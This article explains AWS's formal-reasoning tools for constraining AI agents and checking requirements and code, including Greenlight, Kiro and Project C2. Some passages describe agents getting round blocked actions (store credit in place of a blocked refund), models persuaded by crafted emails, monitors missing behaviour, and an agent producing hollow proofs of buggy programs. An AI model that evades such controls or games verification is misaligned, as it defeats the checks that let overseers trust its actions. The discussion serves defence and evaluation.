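With ten tools and 20 calls, there are 10^20 possible sequences of tools, before counting the different values in each call. Induction is a standard way to prove something about all of them. Let T be the total refunded so far in a task, in dollars, and suppose the gateway allows a new refund of *a* dollars only if T + *a* ≤ 100. T starts at 0, which is within the limit. Each allowed refund brings the total to T + *a*, which is also within the limit. The total therefore never exceeds $100, however many calls the agent makes.

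The same argument fails for the original rule, which requires only that *a* ≤ 100. If T is 90 and *a* is 90, the gateway allows the refund and the total becomes 180. A solver searching for a way to exceed $100 can return these two refunds as a counterexample.

Showing that a policy holds in one scenario does not establish that it holds in others. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes to AWS the backwards reasoning that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any. Even a proof covers only the rules and tools described to the solver, so a team has to repeat it when either changes.

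Rules that depend on earlier actions can solve the ten-refund case. According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Greenlight's rules can take into account what has already happened in a task. With a limit on the total, the gateway would allow the first $90 refund and block the other nine. AWS has also released Dogwood, an open-source language for writing rules about sequences of actions. These rules can limit spending or require one action before another.

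The company still has to set a limit on the total, because the solver can't infer that ten refunds are too many. The total also has to carry over between tasks. If a customer obtains the ten refunds in ten separate conversations, a rule that covers only the current task will count one refund each time. Several agents serving the same customer raise a similar problem, and AWS has announced support for multi-agent systems but not yet released it.

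Most customer uses of Greenlight are still plans. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. It also wants to record the reason for each decision. Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. Neither company has reported results.

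### When the rulebook is wrong

In IEEE Spectrum's *AWS Greenlight Uses Formal Logic to Constrain AI Agents* (2026), André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, raised concerns about the translation of rules from English and about specifications that are themselves mistaken. In the refund example, the LLM would mistranslate the rule if the handbook allowed $100 per order and it drafted a limit of $100 per refund. If the company lowered the limit to $50 but nobody updated the handbook, the agent would overpay even with a correct translation.

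The analyst Frank Dickson, of Dickson Research, similarly says in CBINEWS's report that a consistent rulebook can still be wrong. He adds that many companies keep their real rules in old folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unrecorded exceptions.

AWS's answer is to have people review the drafts, with a list of the calls each change would block. Reviewers can spot an overly strict rule more easily than a loose one, because they can see the ordinary calls it would stop, whereas with a loose rule they have to notice that a call is missing from the list. LoanLogics has thousands of policies, so reviewers there could tire of approving rules just as they tire of approving actions. But they would approve each rule only once, while an agent may repeat an action thousands of times a day.

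This review matters because LLMs often mistranslate rules, as AWS's own researchers found with chatbot policies. Garman seems to expect the review to take work. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes him telling the consulting firms that install AWS products that customers "need your help" to put these tools into practice.

Some instructions can't be translated exactly into formal rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told CBINEWS that a finance department can set a refund limit, but that a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. A company can partly get around this by setting firm limits on what the agent can decide. For example, the agent decides how generous to be with an upset customer, and the gateway keeps the amount under $100. AWS calls this a "safety envelope",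 which limits the cost of poor judgement but doesn't improve the judgement itself. The security, legal, finance and communications departments also have to agree on the rules before anyone can translate them.

Bellamkonda would also ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. The gateway blocks tools that nobody has approved, but it is less clear what happens when an agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way. For example, if the agent may send email and the rules restrict only the recipients, it can promise a customer a free flight.

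AWS's documentation describes other limits, and Dickson praises it for listing the assumptions behind each result. The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof still holds but the wrong person gets the money. A refund tool that pays out but reports a failure would leave the running total too low.

A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. This is harmless in a permit rule, because actions are denied by default and an unexpected spelling only leads to a refusal. But a forbid rule can fail to block an action it was meant to block. If the rule forbids discounts on "limited_edition" products and the agent writes "limited-edition", the rule doesn't match, and a broader permit rule may allow the discount.

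The solver also fails to reach a conclusion on some questions. A permission check covers only the gateway that the team names, so the agent may still have a route through another one. A sandbox can close those routes if the agent runs inside it.

Because of these limits, Dickson advises companies to first run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, give each rule a named owner, and treat every "verified, assuming…" result as a list of assumptions to check. Until companies trust the rules, a person should stay involved in any action that cannot be undone.

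### Limiting actions and shaping behaviour

AWS presents Greenlight as the first service of its kind in its press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*. Dickson notes that enforcing rules outside the agent is not new. AgentCore Policy already did it, and so does the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft released as open-source software in April 2026. In Dickson's view, Greenlight's real advance is that it checks the rules before they reach the agent, searching possible sequences of tool calls for violations and for permissions that are dangerous in combination. This makes little difference for a limit on a single call, such as the $100 refund, because the refusal is the same whether or not a solver checked the rule beforehand.

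Anthropic has tried to reduce misbehaviour by training the model itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Models also behaved better after training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

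This kind of training changes how a model tends to behave, whereas a gateway limits the actions it can take. A well-trained agent might recognise the tenth $90 refund as fraud, or decline to promise a free flight, even though no rule mentions either. But a model that scores well on a test may still fail on the next case, and a clever enough email may still persuade it to misbehave. The gateway will block every $500 refund, but it will also allow a $60 refund to a customer who is plainly lying. OpenAI also monitors its agents as they work, which can reveal harmful behaviour that no rule describes, although a monitor can miss such behaviour or detect it too late.

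A model's tendencies also affect how often an agent tries to work around the rules. When the gateway blocks a $500 refund, one agent may pass the customer to a person, while another may look for a permitted tool that achieves the same thing, such as issuing $500 in store credit. If nobody wrote a rule about store credit when approving that tool, only the model's training can keep the agent from issuing it.

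## Checking requirements and code in software development

A developer who asks an AI coding assistant for a "delete" button leaves most of the decisions to the assistant, such as whether to erase the record or only hide it. The code will run either way. AWS uses automated reasoning to check both requirements and code. Kiro, its coding assistant, can check written requirements before it generates code. Project C2, which AWS announced on 30 November 2026, searches existing code for rare faults.

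### From a request to written requirements

Kiro turns a request into requirements, then writes a design and a list of tasks, and then writes code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional check that comes after the requirements and before the design.

The requirements follow fixed sentence patterns, such as "WHEN an order is canceled, THE Order System SHALL refund all payments". These patterns make the requirements easier to translate into logic, because the WHEN part becomes a condition and the SHALL part its consequence. An LLM first rewrites requirements that are too vague to check. In one example, five requirements for deleting a property from a landlord's account became eight. The three new ones covered cases the first draft had omitted, such as a property with active leases.

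As with chatbot answers, Kiro then gets several translations of each requirement and has a solver group the equivalent ones. "Remove the record" may mean deleting the record in some translations and only hiding it in others. Kiro measures this disagreement as entropy. By the usual formula, ten translations have an entropy of 0 if they all agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 3.3 bits if all ten differ. If the entropy is low, Kiro accepts the most common meaning. If it is high, Kiro discards the translations, and someone has to reword the requirement. If it is in between, Kiro asks the developer which of the two leading meanings they intended. This is safer than a majority vote, since Hou and colleagues found that the largest group was often wrong when translations split.

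### Two requirements that clash in one case

Kiro's developers give the example of an order system with five rules. Two of them, in shortened form, are:

- Rule A: if an order is submitted and the item is in stock, fulfil the order.
- Rule B: if an order has been cancelled and refunded, do not fulfil it.

Each rule is reasonable, and they rarely interfere with each other:

| Submitted and in stock? | Cancelled and refunded? | What the rules require |
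|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Fulfil |
| No | Yes | Do not fulfil |
| Yes | Yes | Fulfil and do not fulfil |

The rules have three conditions (submitted, in stock, and cancelled and refunded), so there are eight combinations of true and false. The solver looks for one that no outcome can satisfy, and finds exactly one:

```
submitted = true
in_stock = true
cancelled_and_refunded = true
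```

The rules can conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order. Someone who tested new orders and cancelled orders separately would miss the conflict. Kiro asks the developer about it in plain English, and the developer either decides which rule takes precedence or narrows one of them.

The solver also looks for gaps, which are cases where no rule applies. In the full example, the rules don't cover an order that is neither submitted nor cancelled. The developer then decides whether that omission was intentional.

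Some of these findings are false alarms, because people leave a lot of background knowledge unwritten. If the shop's website never lets customers resubmit a cancelled order, rules A and B cannot clash. Kiro has an LLM guess such facts several times and keeps the ones that recur, but its developers say this step has the most room for improvement.

Developers can also let an LLM answer the questions for them. This may remove a contradiction, but then nobody has confirmed that the new rule is what the developers wanted.

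The analysis takes minutes, and Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* says developers can skip it for small features that they understand well. Neither document measures how many faults the analysis prevents, but Kiro's developers cite evidence that unclear requirements cause faults. In experiments, making clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory reduced the success rate of the generated code by 20–40%.

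### Testing a property on many inputs

Kiro also plans property-based tests in its design stage. An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether cancelling a $30 order produces a $30 refund. A property-based test states something that should be true of every order, such as "after a cancellation, the total refunded equals the total paid". Software then generates many orders and checks the property on each. These might include cases the developer may not have thought of, such as an order with three payments or one that the shop had already partly refunded.

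This is testing, not proof. If one order in a million triggers a fault, a test of 1,000 random orders has about a 0.1% chance of including such an order, and a test needs about three million orders for a 95% chance.

Well-chosen test inputs are more likely to expose faults. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes how engineers test the software behind S3, AWS's storage service. They favour inputs that read and write the same stored objects, because operations on different objects can't produce inconsistent data. They check each change in hundreds of millions of scenarios before it reaches customers. That many tests would probably reveal a fault that occurs once in a million scenarios, but could easily miss one that occurs once in a trillion.

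A property also inherits any mistake in the requirement behind it, such as wrongly leaving delivery charges out of refunds.

### How Project C2 searches for rare orderings

Some faults, called race conditions, depend on the order of events. Suppose two servers each try to withdraw $60 from an account that holds $100. If one finishes before the other starts, the second reads a balance of $40 and rejects the withdrawal. If both read the balance before either withdraws the money, both withdrawals go through.

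The number of possible orders grows quickly as machines are added. Two machines that take four steps each can interleave them in 70 ways, and three machines in 34,650. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) gives the example of Paxos, a protocol that lets several machines agree on a value. The events in one round among three machines can happen in over 90,000 orders. A computer could try all of these, but lost messages, retries and duplicates make the number grow exponentially. Leo de Moura, Lean's founder, told Computer Weekly that exhaustively testing a complex distributed protocol could take longer than the lifetime of the sun.

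A proof by induction can cover all these orders, just as it can show that an agent's total refunds stay under $100. Here, the condition that every step must preserve might be that two machines never settle on different values. The steps include sending, receiving, losing and repeating a message.

KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* describes C2's method in six steps. C2 reads the code and documentation to work out what the system should do, then tries to prove that the system does it, using tools such as Lean. If the proof fails, C2 either revises its account of the intended behaviour or treats the mismatch as a bug. When it finds a bug, it writes a test that triggers the fault in the real program. It then rates the severity, develops a fix, tests it and proves it correct.

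The test matters because a failed proof is weak evidence of a bug. The LLM may have failed to find a proof that exists. Lahiri (2026) makes the same point in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, a paper from Microsoft Research.

One of AWS's examples, which Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, describes, involves a database spread over several servers, one of which acts as leader. The leader manages leases, which give a program temporary control of some resource. The fault needs the following sequence:

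1. The leader starts to process a batch of expired leases.
2. It loses its leadership to another server.
3. The new leader reassigns one of the resources.
4. The old leader continues through its outdated batch and acts on that resource.

AWS says a system that should have one payment processor could end up with two, and customers might pay twice. Another example is a database that stops accepting new data after it fails to write to disk. A background retry could clear the error while the earlier data was still missing from disk, and a reboot would then lose that data.

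### Over 800 bugs, but few details

AWS reports that C2 found over 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects and says it shared fixes with the maintainers. Brooker and a colleague, Soonho Kong, say they have run C2 on hundreds of codebases and found similar bugs in nearly all of them. AWS also uses C2 on its own database and storage services.

Brooker writes that the bugs' effects range from losing a few bits of data to taking a whole system offline, but doesn't say how many bugs fall at either end. KBY Technologies notes that AWS has not named the projects, said how many bugs the maintainers confirmed or fixed, or published a false-positive rate. Without the projects' names, outsiders can't ask the maintainers about the bugs. AWS does measure false alarms elsewhere. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an AWS benchmark in which AI models often flagged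 safe code as vulnerable.

The developers of aprover, another tool that uses an LLM and a solver, have published more, reporting 57 memory-safety defects in 10 open-source projects. People checked all 57 in the source code, and the developers reproduced 56 by running the software. The maintainers of jq, one of the projects, accepted two of the defects as security advisories.

C2 writes a test for each bug, so most of the 800 are probably real, meaning that the software can behave as described. It is less clear how many matter, because a test can force events into an order that would almost never occur in normal use.

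### Do frontier models miss these bugs?

Brooker says C2 finds bugs that "even the most advanced AI models aren't finding". AWS made the same claim about LLMs generally at the launch, according to The News International's *Amazon Web Services drops new bugfinder service* (2026). But AWS has published no comparison in which a model working alone searched the same 22 projects.

The closest outside evidence, Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, only partly supports AWS. Category Labs develops Monad, a blockchain that processes transactions in parallel. One Monad bug appeared only under some orderings and had crashed a single computer on a test network. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find this bug from the code and a design document. It found the bug, without needing to complete a proof, after the researchers gave it a formal specification of what the code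 should do and asked for a counterexample.

A second bug was in a design document. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in an ordinary review but found it while attempting a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it that month without a proof, and Opus 4.8 did so in June. Category Labs warns that it ran few trials and that the newer models' training data may have included earlier discussions of the bug.

These results make AWS's claim plausible for some bugs. But AWS made the claim five months after the last of these trials, and models improved within months, so the results may already have been out of date. The results also suggest that much of the benefit comes from stating the intended behaviour exactly, which a team could do with an ordinary coding agent and a free theorem prover. C2 may do it more cheaply or reliably, but AWS has not published evidence of that.

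Lahiri's study compared the two approaches on 206 short Python programs, half of them with bugs. An LLM working alone judged every program and was right 72% of the time, making about 58 errors. In the other approach, an LLM translated the programs into formal languages and a verifier checked the results. This gave verdicts on 128 programs, of which about 10 were wrong. The LLM alone still gave more correct answers, about 148 to 118, because the verifier left 78 programs undecided. AWS's chatbot checks similarly reduce wrong verdicts but leave more cases undecided. The typical program in the study had only seven lines, so the results are weak evidence about distributed systems.

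### What a proof leaves out

Lahiri also tested an agent that translated and proved each program without separate stages or safeguards. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier accepted these proofs, but they did not show that the original programs were correct. Lahiri's method reduces this risk by hiding the goal from the LLM during translation and preventing it from changing the translation afterward.

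C2 also depends on an LLM's understanding of the code. If the LLM misunderstands the code, the reproducing test should catch most false bug reports. But no such test catches the opposite error, in which C2 proves something about a simplified system and misses a fault in the real one.

Category Labs, for example, spent four person-weeks in 2025 proving that users would always be able to pay their transaction fees. The proof covered a model of the design, but the bug that crashed the test computer was in the code programmers wrote afterwards.

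A proof also establishes only the property that someone stated. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The main theorem states that data below a certain size is unchanged after being compressed and then decompressed, so a program that didn't make files smaller could also satisfy it.

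An AI agent found no memory faults in the verified code after more than 105 million test runs. It did find two faults outside what the theorem covered. A 156-byte file could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive files, and there was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. This is a good result for verification, but the crash would still have affected users.

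Proofs about simultaneous events remain especially hard. In a contest to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust, nobody had solved the challenges on certain types that several threads share, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. A claim to have found hundreds of race conditions is therefore much more credible than a claim that none remain.

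### Security flaws and theorems at other laboratories

Anthropic's Glasswing project searches for security flaws, which an attacker can trigger on purpose even if they would almost never occur by chance. C2 looks for bugs that usually do their damage by accident and matter because of scale. Brooker says that one-in-a-million errors now happen thousands of times a second on AWS. Because the two projects have different targets, comparing their bug counts can't show which method is better.

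*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers also used proofs, working with the company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They worked on the compiled code, which is what a computer runs, so the results don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. Many security properties are also easier to state than a program's purpose. For example, the rule that a program must never write outside its own memory means much the same for a video player as for a database.

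Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Harmonic have used Lean mainly for mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models are trained using the results of Lean's proof checks, and Harmonic's Aristotle writes proofs that Lean checks. An award citation quoted in Lean (2026) calls Lean "the de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics.

These laboratories have an advantage over AWS, because a theorem is usually easier to state exactly than a business requirement. "There are infinitely many primes" means that for every whole number there is a larger prime. Mathematicians agree on what each of these words means, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines them. There are no shared definitions for a requirement like "Refund all payments when an order is cancelled". A company has to decide whether payments include gift cards and delivery charges, and it may later revise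 that decision.

Software engineers are also building a shared vocabulary. *CSLib* (2026), a project with contributors from Amazon and Google DeepMind, aims to do for computer science what Mathlib did for mathematics, though its developers say that Lean's store of computer science is still "quite limited". Such a library can define common concepts like queues and network protocols once for everyone, but not the rules of a particular business, such as what a shop owes a customer who cancels after half the order has shipped.
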